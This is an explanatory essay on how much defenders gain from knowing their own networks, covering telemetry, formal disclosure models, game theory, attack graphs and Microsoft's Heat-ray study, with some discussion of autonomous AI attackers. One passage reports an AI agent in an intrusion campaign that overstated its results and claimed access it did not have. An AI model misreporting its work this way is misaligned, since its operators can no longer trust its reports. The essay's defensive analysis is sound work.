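# How much defenders gain from knowing their own computer systems

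## What a defender knows that an attacker does not

In computer security, a defender is an organisation that looks after a set of computers, and an attacker is anyone who tries to get into them without permission. The defender bought or built the computers, employs the people who use them and can read the computers' logs. An attacker usually starts from outside and can see only what the organisation exposes to the internet. The defender's home-ground advantage is whatever it gains from knowing and controlling the system under attack. How far this advantage can make up for an attacker's greater skill is an open question, and it has become more pressing since AI systems began to carry out large parts of an intrusion by themselves.

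An imaginary company has 1,000 machines, most of them laptops and the rest servers. Its staff and software open about a million login sessions a day. One database, which holds every customer's details, is worth stealing. An intruder cares about the rest of the network mainly as a way to reach that database.

### Four assets

The company holds telemetry, the records that a system keeps of its own activity, such as logins, running programs and network connections. Each session can leave a record of the account, the machine it came from, the machine it reached and the time. Suppose an intruder tricks a payroll clerk into giving up a password and uses it to sign in to a file server. The intruder sees only that the login worked, while the company has a record of that login and every other login the clerk's account has made this year.

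The company also has source code (the human-readable text of its programs) and configuration (the settings that decide how those programs run and which accounts may do what). It can therefore do white-box testing, which means looking for flaws with the code and settings in view. An outsider is limited to black-box testing, which means sending inputs and guessing at flaws from the responses. The company bought or downloaded most of its software, so an attacker can get the same products and study them for months. Only the company's own code and the way everything fits together stay private. For example, the backup software might run on all 1,000 machines under a single account that can also open the database. That would create an attack path from any laptop to the customer records, a chain in which control of one machine or account gives control of the next. The company may have both facts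 in separate inventories and never connect them, a problem Microsoft's John Lambert described by saying that defenders think in lists and attackers think in graphs.

A baseline is a description of normal activity that makes unusual activity stand out. In the example company, three application servers connect to the database all day, the backup machine connects at two in the morning, and nothing else does. A connection from a laptop in marketing is then worth a phone call to check, even if it breaks no rule and carries no malicious software. An intruder who wants to blend in has to spend time inside the network learning what is normal. But normal activity changes as companies hire people, reorganise and install new systems. A detector that treats every change as an attack will have a high false positive rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags. With a million sessions a day,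 even a low rate means many unnecessary calls.

Finally, the company can change the system. It can reset the clerk's password, unplug a machine, or remove the backup account's access to the database. It can also set traps such as decoys and honeytokens. A decoy is a fake machine, page or file that has no honest use, so contact with it suggests an intruder. A honeytoken is a fake password or key that reveals an intruder when it is later used. The company can also use moving-target defence, repeatedly changing addresses, configurations or software layouts so that what an attacker has learned becomes outdated. The ability to make changes is a power rather than a piece of knowledge, but it belongs with the other assets because knowledge is of little use to a company that can't act on it, and because an intruder has to discover every change.

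### What the attacker brings

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists asymmetries that favour each side. Defenders determine the digital terrain and can observe their networks, and attacks take time. Attackers choose whom to strike, when, and with what goal. The paper also lists that attackers must penetrate all defences and that they need only one success, which can both be true of the same intrusion. An attacker can try any number of times to get a first foothold in the example company and needs to succeed only once. Getting from there to the database takes several more steps, and the company has a chance to notice each of them. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement, and one would expect home-ground advantage to matter most at this stage.

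Failure also harms the defender far more than the attacker. An attacker who guesses a password wrong loses a second or two, and can move on to another company if this one proves too hard to break into. A company whose customer records are stolen can't undo the theft. The attacker also chooses when to strike, so it can wait for an evening when an administrator has switched off a firewall rule to test something.

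Another factor is generality, the ability to work on many kinds of system and switch methods without preparing for a particular target. An intruder who knows only Windows gets stuck on a Linux database server, while one with more generality reads the error message, looks up the manual and continues. Generality can also partly replace local knowledge. Someone who has seen five hundred corporate networks can guess a lot about the next one, including where the backups are probably kept.

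An autonomous AI attacker is a program built around an AI model that plans and carries out an intrusion with little human direction. It combines speed and broad skill with the ability to repeat attacks at little cost. Speed alone is not new. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), by MalwareTech, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, traces self-spreading attacks back to a program that a Cornell student, Robert Tappan Morris, released in 1988, and argues that defences against even the fastest attacks need no AI. That argument is persuasive about worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine by a method fixed in advance, so closing the hole they use stops them. Attacks that drew on a broader range of methods used to need people, who are slow and expensive. An AI agent that finds one hole closed can look for another, and its operator can set copies of it on ten thousand companies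 at once.

So far, AI's broad skill has mostly gone into ordinary methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. In most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). But the most capable models are improving. By December, two had solved the hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attack and defence, that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). The range contained no planted flaw, so the models had to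 find an unintended way in.

An AI attacker still starts out unfamiliar with the network it breaks into. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* analyzes an intrusion campaign run largely through an AI agent that regularly overstated its results. The agent claimed access it did not have and treated public information as a significant find, and its human operators had to check whether credentials worked. This was partly a defect in the model, and better models should do it less, but it was also partly a result of working in somebody else's network. The example company knows which of its passwords work and which of its documents are already on its website.

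### Who knows the network better

*The Defender's Advantage*, a handbook from the security firm Mandiant, now part of Google Cloud, argues that organisations have a fundamental advantage because they face attacks in their own environment and control the ground on which they meet an adversary. "We own the battlefield", writes Stuart McKenzie, one of the firm's senior vice presidents, in the foreword. The introduction adds that organisations struggle to capitalise on this advantage. McKenzie blames badly deployed tools, too few trained people and a poor understanding of the threats, and only rarely a shortage of tools. A later edition, published by Google Cloud, quotes Mandiant's founder, Kevin Mandia, who tells organisations that they "should know more" about their systems and infrastructure than any attacker does. Mandia is describing a position that defenders can reach but may not yet hold,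 and Mandiant sells help in reaching it.

Rob Joyce took the opposite view in *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), a rare public talk. At the time he ran Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks. He told a security conference in San Francisco that the key to the unit's success was "knowing that network better than the people who set it up"; Ferran (2016), in *Head of NSA's Elite Hacking Unit*, gives the fullest account. Joyce described the stages of an attack as reconnaissance, a first break-in, a lasting foothold, the installation of tools, lateral movement and the removal of data. His teams would keep probing and waiting until a weakness appeared, even a temporary one. On large networks they seldom needed a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists when attackers first use it. The trade magazine eWeek reported that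 he also said people would be surprised by the difference between what runs on their network and what they think runs there.

An outsider could plausibly come to know a network better than its owner does. In the example company, the administrator may have inherited the network from somebody else and may look after it only part-time. An intelligence agency can assign several people to map it full-time.

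Still, Joyce offered no figures, and the networks his teams knew well were presumably the ones they had managed to get into. He also had his employer's interests to consider. Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, wondered why the NSA had him speak publicly, and guessed that the agency thinks it is too sophisticated for such advice to slow it down much, or wants others to think so. Joyce's concessions are perhaps better evidence than his boasts. "Well-run networks really do make our job hard", he said, and few things frustrated his teams more than being inside a network and knowing where the target was, but having no path to it. Schneier also relays a point that the researcher Nicholas Weaver took from the talk. One-way monitoring, which sends records to a place an intruder can't reach, makes work harder for the NSA's hackers because the defender can later see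 what happened and remove what the hackers left behind.

Joyce and Mandia therefore largely agree about what a defender can know, but they disagree about how much a typical defender actually knows.

### Why the question matters for advanced AI

K. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the optimistic view a much larger role in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argues that AI could reach superhuman skill as a collection of specialised services, each with a bounded task, before anyone builds a general agent that pursues its own goals. People could then use those services to prepare defences before an opponent exists. Drexler names four steps: run design contests between simulated attackers and defenders, weighted in the attackers' favour; deploy the resulting defences in advance, with resources to spare; maintain surveillance good enough to put an upper limit on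 what any untrusted actor could physically do; and maintain security measures that forestall threats within that limit. A rogue agent that appeared in such a world might be extremely intelligent and still achieve little, because its power would depend on how its capabilities compared with everyone else's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a "superpower", in hacking for example, as a capability well beyond that of the rest of civilisation combined, and the rogue agent would not have one in a prepared world. Drexler adds that some practical operating systems already have mathematically provable security guarantees. He calls his proposal an abstract sketch, and it mainly concerns physical security, with computer networks a smaller part.

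Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes Drexler's services as including superintelligent anomaly detectors that notice rogue agents causing trouble. Even a superintelligent detector needs telemetry, a baseline to compare it with, and somebody with the authority to act on its alarms. A narrow service that has these might well hold off a broader attacker, but without them its intelligence is of little use. The argument therefore depends mostly on defenders having prepared their own systems. Ordinary company networks already exist and offer a small, imperfect test of that premise.

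People disagree about whether defenders will make the preparations, even over the next few years. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* presents joint work with the NCSC on how AI can help harden systems, detect intrusions and respond to them, and on foundations that organisations can build now to keep a defender's advantage as AI improves. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, is more guarded about the present. He says in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can, and cites the researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. In the example company, anyone who wants to remove the backup account's rights must first persuade the person who gets blamed when backups fail.

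### Could know, has on record, acts on in time

Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate what a defender could know, what it has on record and what it acts on in time. In the earlier example, the intruder uses the payroll clerk's password to reach the backup machine, takes over the backup account and opens the database. If nobody turned on logging for the backup machine, the company could have known about the session but has no record of it there. If the machine did log the session, the company has a record, but it is one line among a million from that day. Someone may find it a month later, when customers start to ask how their details got out. The company acts in time only if a person or a program connects the activity of the clerk's account, the backup account and the database, and cuts the intruder off before they finish copying the data.

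Mandia's claim is about what a defender could know. Joyce, remarking on what really runs on a network, points to the gap between that and what owners have on record. McKenzie warns in the foreword that even when data is available, analysts with too much of it can miss critical events.

To stop an intruder, a company must keep dwell time, the time between entry and detection, shorter than the time the intruder needs to reach its target. If an intruder needs three weeks to get from the clerk's account to the database, a weekly review of odd logins gives the company two or three chances to catch it. If an AI attacker needs an hour, the same review will almost always come too late. The company knows just as much about its systems in both cases, but it can rarely use that knowledge in time against the faster attacker.

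### What each kind of evidence can show

Different kinds of study address different parts of this problem. In a formal model, researchers specify what each side knows and work out its best strategy, which shows when private knowledge is valuable in principle. These models generally assume that the defender uses everything it knows. Network analysis uses attack graphs, which are maps of machines and accounts where each link shows how control of one gives control of another. An owner can use these graphs to see how many routes lead to the database and which link to cut, but they don't show whether anyone will cut it.

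Controlled experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. Researchers can give source code to only some testers, hide decoys in only some networks, or set AI attackers against AI defenders on a cyber range. These experiments are less realistic, however, because a range rarely contains the unusual but harmless activity found among a million real sessions a day. Tests on recorded data include that activity, but a recorded attacker can't adapt to the detector.

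Field statistics and surveys cover many organisations and give some idea of how much defenders have on record and how long intruders stay. They omit intrusions that nobody found, which may well be the ones where the defender knew least. Case reports can trace a single fact from the log where it first appeared to the person who did or didn't act on it. But somebody chose to publish each report, so they are a much better guide to how a defender's knowledge fails than to how often it fails.

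## Formal models of when private knowledge helps a defender

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of military ciphers to assume that the enemy knows how a cipher works. Security then has to rest on the key, the short secret that sets the cipher up for a particular user or message. Ross Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, traces today's arguments about publishing source code back to this advice. Many programmers have stretched it into the slogan "there is no security through obscurity."

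Kerckhoffs's principle, which is narrower than the slogan, tells a defender to rely on a secret that is hard to guess and easy to replace. An army can change a key overnight, but it needs new machines if a spy copies the plans of its cipher machine. Most of what a company knows about its own network falls between the key and the machine's design. The example company can change the backup account's password in a minute. It can't so easily change which machines run the backup software or what connects to the database, and an intruder can learn both by looking around. Formal models give some idea of how much this kind of knowledge helps a defender.

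### Why hiding works best the first time

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) contrasted the programmers' slogan, "no security through obscurity", with a wartime one, "loose lips sink ships". He judges a disclosure by how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. An army that publishes a map of its minefields greatly helps the enemy and gains nothing. Volunteers who publish the code of a popular program may tell attackers little that they couldn't find out anyway, and they let strangers point out flaws and fix them. Some disclosures, such as a warning about a new flaw, help both sides, and some help neither.

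Computer security usually falls nearer the open end, which Swire attributes to attackers being able to repeat their attacks. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an earlier draft, illustrates this with a pit covered in leaves. The first trespasser falls in, but if he climbs out or a friend sees him fall, everyone walks round the pit from then on. Hiding therefore helps most when attackers are attacking for the first time, learn little from the attempt and can't tell each other what they learned. It helps less with firewalls and mass-market software, because attackers can probe them repeatedly with almost no effort, see whether each probe worked, and tell everyone else within the hour.

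A defender can put repeat attackers back in the position of first-time attackers by randomly replacing old hidden defences with new ones, which is the idea behind moving-target defence. Swire notes that software that changes unpredictably may stop working with other software, and that authorised users have to keep up with the changes, as he did when a government job required him to change his password every 90 days.

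Surveillance, unlike most hidden defences, can stay secret after an intruder encounters it. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but one who walks past a hidden camera learns nothing unless the owner later publishes the pictures. Swire's example is the Zimmermann telegram of the First World War, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. British intelligence decrypted it and made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that Germany wouldn't suspect its codes had been broken. Telemetry resembles the camera, while a decoy is closer to the pit because an intruder may recognise it after touching it. Even telemetry loses some of its secrecy when the company acts on it, since an intruder whose stolen account stops working can guess that somebody noticed.

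The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's argument, pointing out that anyone can run a program as many times as they need to attack it. Swire answered that this may not be possible when the program runs on someone else's system, in an exchange Aitel (2004) posted to a mailing list as *Re: Security & Obscurity*. Both points seem right, because an attacker can practise on the example company's backup software in private but can learn some things about the company's network only through activity the company might see.

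In interviews with security experts in 2001, Swire also found that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script written by somebody else and gave up if a step failed. This protected many systems whose owners had done nothing special, but only against attackers who couldn't adapt the script. An AI agent that can work out why a step failed removes much of that protection.

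### When both sides can read the code

People have argued a lot about whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that it helps both equally under ideal conditions.

His argument starts from how testing makes software more reliable. Testers find the easy bugs first, and each further bug takes longer. In a large program, after *t* hours of testing and fixing, the chance of a failure in the next hour is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. The same holds if we count only bugs that let an attacker in. Suppose nobody outside the original programming team can see the source code, and this makes every bug λ times harder to find. Attackers then need λ times as long to find any bug that remains. But the testers have also worked without the code, so they have done only 1/λ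 as much effective testing and left more of the easy bugs behind. The two effects cancel, and the attacker's chance per hour is still *K*/*t*.

This depends on neither side having the code. If testers can read it and attackers can't, the attacker's chance falls to *K*/(λ*t*), which Anderson derives on the way to his main result. This is about the closest these models come to a formula for the value of white-box testing to a defender. Anderson thinks commercial products rarely keep this advantage, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the code soon do far more work than a few dozen insiders with it. The example company's private programs don't have all those outside testers, so the company could keep the whole factor of λ if it does the testing. In the later version of the paper, Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. That advantage is useful,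 but modest against an attacker that can run a thousand copies of itself.

The symmetry result requires a large number of independent flaws, which people find at random and fix immediately. The last assumption is perhaps the least realistic, yet publishing a flaw helps both sides equally only if defenders act on it as fast as attackers do. Anderson reports that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems, on average, only at the eighth report, and that customers often have good reason to delay an update that might break something important. When he wrote, most attacks over networks used flaws that already had a fix. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study, found that full disclosure of flaws made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than more limited disclosure did.

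Flaws are not independent either, because finding one can lead people to others. The processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years, and few people outside the industry had paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Obscurity had delayed the testing that might have exposed the weak design earlier.

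Even if every assumption holds, the attacker has an advantage when a system has many flaws that are each hard to find. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 0.1%. If hiding the code makes bugs five times harder for the attacker to find, the attacker needs 5,000 hours. A thousand AI agents testing in parallel, each at the same rate, would finish that in about five hours.

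### One secret with a hundred possible values

Anderson's model covers flaws that neither side knows at the start. A company also knows many facts that an intruder doesn't, such as where things are. Swire's model covers these facts, but Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called it "semi-mathematical" because it ranks its factors high or low without using numbers. A small example can supply numbers.

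Suppose the example company puts the login page of its backup system at one of *N* = 100 addresses, all equally likely, and an intruder tries them one at a time. If nobody is watching, the secret only delays the intruder. An intruder who never repeats a guess needs 50.5 tries on average. If the company redraws the address at random from all 100 after every try, earlier guesses are useless and the average rises to 100. The intruder gets in either way, and if the guessing is automated, the extra tries may take only a few seconds.

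Now suppose the company detects each wrong guess with probability *d* = 0.05, and detection ends the attack. With a fixed address, the right guess is equally likely to come at any position in the sequence, and the intruder reaches it only if the company has missed every earlier guess. Averaging over the hundred positions gives a success probability of (1 − (1 − *d*)^*N*)/(*Nd*), or about 20%. With redrawing, each try has a 0.01 chance of finding the page and a 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 chance of missing it and alerting the company. The probability that the intruder finds the page before alerting the company is therefore 0.01/(0.01 + 0.0495), or about 17%.

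So even poor detection cuts the chance of a break-in from 100% to one in five, and constantly moving the page lowers it by only another three percentage points. For a fixed address, the chance is close to 1/(*Nd*), so doubling either the number of addresses or the detection rate brings it down to about 10%. But if *d* is zero, an intruder with enough time will get in however many addresses there are.

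Assuming that an intruder never comes back favors the defender, because someone running AI agents can send another copy or use another stolen account. The table shows what happens if the intruder gets ten attempts, each ending when the company detects the intruder, and remembers every address it has ruled out.

| Wrong guesses detected | Address stays fixed | Company moves page after each detection | Company moves page after every try |
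|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99% | 89% | 84% |
| 50% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

With 5% detection and a fixed address, the intruder almost always wins, because it would make about 200 guesses on average before the company caught it ten times, and there are only 100 addresses. Moving the page after each detection makes the intruder's notes worthless. The result is the same as for ten separate intruders who get one attempt each and never communicate, which is Swire's point about communication between attackers. Moving it only after detections also provides about two thirds of the benefit of moving it after every try, with much less disruption.

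None of the figures in the top row is reassuring for the company. In the bottom row, the company detects half of the wrong guesses, and moving the page hardly matters. Concealment helps little without detection, and change helps most when detection is weak and the attacker can try again with little effort. Real decoys and moving targets are more complicated than a hundred equally likely addresses, and only experiments can show how well they work.

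Companies also have more than one defence and face more than one attacker. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models attackers who learn from their attempts. Each attempt may break a defence, which then stays broken for that attacker. It may also alert the defender, who then removes the attacker and repairs everything. In one example, Lohn assumes 15 defences that each take 20 attempts on average to break, and a 5% chance of detection per attempt. He calculates that the risk of any of 100,000 attackers getting through is under 5%.

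That figure looks too low. Lohn's formula gives every attacker the average number of attempts, but some get more by luck, and with 100,000 attackers those matter most. On these numbers, an attacker has about a 51% chance of breaking any one defence before being detected, and so about one chance in 22,000 of breaking 15 in a row. On average, four or five of the 100,000 would get through. The company needs 22 defences to bring the risk back under 5%. Lohn's main conclusion still holds, because on the corrected figures about seven more defences offset a hundredfold increase in attackers. But the defences have to be independent, and in the example company an intruder who takes over the backup account bypasses most of them at once.

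Lohn also considers defences that only slow an attacker down until someone notices. If attackers get through each one in half the time and detection gets no faster, the defender needs twice as many. If both sides speed up equally, the defender needs only a few more, to cover the extra attempts attackers have time to make.

### When the attacker watches first

An attacker can learn by watching a defender as well as from failed attacks. In a security game, the defender decides how to spread its guards, and the attacker observes the arrangement before choosing a target. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game.

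Suppose the example company has one analyst, who can closely watch either the database or the file server each night. An intruder can attack one of them. The table gives the company's loss, and the intruder gains the same amount.

| | Intruder goes for the database | Intruder goes for the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst watches the database | 0 | 1 |
| Analyst watches the file server | 3 | 0 |

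If the analyst always watches the database and the intruder knows this, the intruder takes the file server and the company loses 1. The analyst can do better by choosing at random each night, with a three-in-four chance of watching the database. The intruder then gains 3 a quarter of the time if it attacks the database, or 1 three quarters of the time if it attacks the file server. Both average 0.75, and the intruder can't do better by studying the analyst's habits. Hiding each night's choice therefore cuts the company's average nightly loss from 1 to 0.75, while hiding the odds saves nothing against an intruder who plays well. As in Kerckhoffs's principle, the odds can be public like a cipher, provided each night's choice stays secret like a key.

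Hiding the odds can help against a careless intruder. If the intruder always goes for the database, the company can watch it every night and lose nothing until the intruder notices. In other cases the company does better by revealing the odds. Suppose the intruder loses 3 if caught, and the analyst watches the database 60% of the time. Attacking either target then loses the intruder 0.6 on average, so an intruder who knows the odds stays away. One who wrongly believes that the analyst always watches the database will go for the file server, and will get in on 60% of nights. This kind of deterrence requires an attacker with something to lose, and the operator of an AI agent may lose only a stolen password and a little computing time.

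The game also assumes that the company has listed every target. If the list omits a forgotten server from which an intruder can reach the database, the analyst never watches that server, and the intruder gains 3 every time, no matter how carefully the odds were chosen. The company might have learned from an attack graph that the server mattered.

### What happens when both sides invest more

In the models so far, each side's effort is fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, find that when attackers and defenders both put in more effort, the increase tends to favour attackers at first and defenders later.

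Their model of software flaws assumes a system with *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can use any flaw it finds that the defender has missed, so the expected number of these zero-days is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*. With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and falls later because the defender has found most of the flaws that the attacker finds.

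Under the same formula, private knowledge multiplies the defender's effort, so it helps little when the defender makes little effort. Suppose reading its own source code lets the defender find flaws twice as fast. If each side would otherwise find one flaw, the defender now finds two, and the expected number of zero-days drops only from 0.9 to 0.8. If each side would otherwise find five, the defender now finds ten, and the expected number drops from 2.5 to zero.

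Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that finding flaws doesn't get harder. They report that relaxing these assumptions in reasonable ways doesn't change the basic pattern. If both sides use similar automated tools, they will probably find more of the same flaws, which favours the defender. New flaws are a bigger worry, because a defender can find nearly all the flaws only if it finds them faster than its programmers and suppliers add them. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that a defender closes every flaw it finds, which is optimistic, as Anderson's mainframe customers show.

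A companion model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern for essentially the same reason, which is that the attacker exploits gaps until the defender has enough forces to cover them all. The defender can't tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. Suppose there are ten possible points of attack, at most one unit of force at any point, and an attacker that needs twice the defender's strength to break through. Then 1.2 units of the attacking force get through if each side has two units, and none do if each has five. The attacker's advantage in this model comes from its private knowledge of where it will strike. On a computer network, an intruder leaves traces as it moves, so telemetry can reveal some of that knowledge, and a company that reads the traces in time can concentrate its effort too.

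### Defenders who don't invest

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) accept the scaling result but point out that it assumes defenders respond to risk by spending more. Large technology companies do, but many other organisations, which the paper calls trailing-edge organisations, run old software, have few security staff and take months to install updates. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32% figure may overstate how many businesses update that quickly, since having a policy is easier than following it.

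Murphy and Stone think this neglect was often a reasonable risk because breaking into a company took skilled people, vulnerable companies far outnumbered attackers, and most small firms weren't worth the trouble. They call this a form of "security by obscurity". In Swire's terms, such a firm relied on never being attacked a first time. AI makes each additional attack easier, so this obscurity protects fewer firms.

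AI also shortens the time a firm has to install an update. Attackers can learn roughly where a flaw was from the description of its fix, but turning that into a working attack used to take skill and time. One of the two authors built working attacks for several serious flaws within hours, using the published descriptions, the history of the code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that is now well out of date. A firm that takes two months to update gives attackers much more time than they need.

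Murphy and Stone are more hopeful about what defenders could do. They expect defenders to eventually gain a decisive advantage in spotting suspicious activity on their own networks, because defenders control the network and can record everything on it if they pay for the equipment and staff. But they expect the benefits of AI to arrive unevenly. Tools that review code can spread quickly, since most companies use the same few programming languages, and a small firm benefits whenever its software suppliers use them. Tools that inventory machines or learn what normal traffic looks like have to fit each company's systems, which takes money and staff time. Home-ground advantage depends mainly on this second kind of tool, and the firms that know their networks least are also the least likely to pay for it.

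## Lists and graphs: finding attack paths in a defender's own network

In April 2015 John Lambert, who founded Microsoft's threat intelligence centre, published a short blog post titled *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. People in computer security still quote it, mostly the title and the warning that follows it: "As long as this is true, attackers win." The graphs he means are attack graphs, which map what an intruder can take over from each starting point.

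Lambert writes that defenders "can have full information about their own network", while attackers have to study it piece by piece. He complains that defenders keep this information in asset databases, management systems and disaster-recovery spreadsheets, which record what the company owns but not how access to one machine can give access to another. For example, Bob might manage the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's passwords, from his own workstation. Any other administrator of that workstation can take over Bob's account and then the domain controller. Those administrators also sign in to other machines, and an intruder on any of those machines has a route to the domain controller too. A spreadsheet that marks the domain controller as critical will probably list Bob's workstation as one of several hundred ordinary PCs.

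Lambert also warns that attackers see the network as it is, while its owner may rely on an old diagram. Joyce made much the same point about what actually runs on a network.

### From a terminal server to the asset

Lambert's main example starts with a terminal server (a computer that many people sign in to at once) used by hundreds of people. Some ways of signing in to a Windows machine leave a password, or something that works like one, where an intruder who controls the machine can copy it. An intruder on the terminal server can therefore wait and collect accounts. These include the accounts of User46, an administrator of the workstation Machine2821, and User128, an administrator of the workstation Machine115. Those workstations in turn expose the accounts of User1 and User34, who are both administrators of the high-value asset, which in the example company would be the customer database.

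The intruder has two routes, one through User46, Machine2821 and User1, and the other through User128, Machine115 and User34. Neither needs a software flaw, so installing every update would not remove them. The table compares each item's probable rank in an ordinary inventory with its distance from the asset.

| Item | Likely place on a list | Links from the asset |
|---|---|---|
| High-value asset | Top | 0 |
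| User1, User34 | High, as administrators of the asset | 1 |
| Machine2821, Machine115 | Low, among thousands of workstations | 2 |
| User46, User128 | Low, as ordinary staff | 3 |
| Terminal server | Fairly high, because hundreds of people use it | 4 |

The list is right about the asset and its administrators. Its worst error is about the two workstations, which need as much protection as the database but get only as much as any other PC.

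A company can find everything that leads to the asset by working backwards from it. It first marks the accounts that control the asset, then the machines that expose those accounts, and so on until a round adds nothing new. Here the search takes four rounds and marks four accounts and three machines, including one machine that hundreds of people use.

The two routes share no link, so breaking both requires cutting a link in each. Each route has four links, which gives 16 possible pairs of cuts. Most of these protect the asset only from an intruder who starts at the terminal server. An intruder might instead start at one of the workstations, perhaps by sending its user a malicious email. To stop that intruder too, both cuts have to come after the workstations, which leaves four pairs. Three of these take away User1's or User34's rights over the asset, which they presumably need for their work.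 The fourth stops User1 from signing in to Machine2821 and User34 from signing in to Machine115.

Microsoft's *PAWs and Attack Graphs*, a later post that reuses Lambert's diagram, recommends that User1 and User34 keep their rights but use them only from dedicated administration workstations that nobody else signs in to. The three original machines then no longer lead to the database, but the new workstations do, so the company has to guard them as closely as the database itself. It also has to change both passwords, because an intruder may already have copied them.

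### How computers find the paths

Security testers used to draw attack graphs by hand. Sheyner and colleagues, in *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (2002), called this tedious, error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. They instead used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule, such as "no intruder ever controls the database." If the rule can be broken, the model checker produces a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that breaks it. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, by Jha, Sheyner and Wing, points out that this sequence is an attack path.

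The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each machine is either under the intruder's control or not, ten machines have 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. The example company's 1,000 machines have 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, without counting accounts or firewall settings. Model checkers can store large groups of states compactly, but as a network grows, it eventually has too many states for them to handle.

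Later tools avoid this by assuming that an intruder never loses access it has gained. Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, describe this as a common way to make the analysis manageable. The program then needs to track only one growing set of things the intruder controls. It adds whatever that set gives access to and repeats until nothing changes. With 1,000 machines, the set can grow at most 999 times after the first break-in, and a simple search has to follow each link only once.

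The assumption is cautious, since a real intruder loses access whenever somebody changes a password or rebuilds a machine. But it also leaves out the defender's responses, so the graph shows where an intruder could eventually get to and almost nothing about whether anybody would stop them on the way.

Finding out whether an attack path exists is much easier than listing all the paths. SpecterOps, which sells software for finding attack paths, argues in *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) that the problem grows out of control. It gives the example of cities that are all joined by roads, where three cities can be visited in six different orders, five in 120 and ten in 3,628,800. But a large count can overstate how hard the paths are to block. Suppose an intruder has to pass through ten stages, with two ways through each, and then use one particular account to reach the database. There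 are 1,024 paths, and removing that account's access to the database blocks them all.

### Heat-ray

Real networks have many possible targets and starting points, and administrators will refuse many of the proposed cuts. At Microsoft, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) tackled this version of the problem in *Heat-ray*. They built a graph of an unnamed organisation with 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups, which are sets of accounts that share permissions. About 4.5 million links recorded who belonged to which group, which accounts and groups could administer which machines, and who had signed in where during eight and a half days in March 2007.

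They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that people had signed in to, and calculated how many others an intruder could reach from each. If people kept signing in to the same machines, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others from 981 of these starting points. In a second test, on 100 machines, they assumed that no login would recur and that an intruder could steal an account only at the moment its owner signed in. An intruder starting from the median machine still reached more than 700 others within a day.

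Heat-ray looks for a small number of links whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. Finding the best set exactly is too slow on a graph this size, so the program uses a sample of starting points to estimate how many short paths cross each link. It shows the administrator 900 suggestions, and the administrator accepts some and rejects others. A machine-learning program uses these answers to estimate which other changes the administrator would accept, and the process repeats.

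After one round, the number of dangerous starting points fell from 981 per 1,000 to 453, mostly because the program found groups with thousands of members that could administer particular machines. After ten rounds it was 41. The ten rounds took under three hours, and 1,745 of the 9,000 suggested changes were accepted. Most of the later changes stopped powerful accounts from signing in where they didn't need to.

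Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules, so their study is a rare direct comparison between lists and graphs. Each rule could make as many suggestions of its type as Heat-ray had made in ten rounds.

| Method | Dangerous starting points per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Limit the most exposed powerful accounts to one machine each | 776 |
| Remove administrator rights from the riskiest groups | 503 |
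| Both rules together | 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

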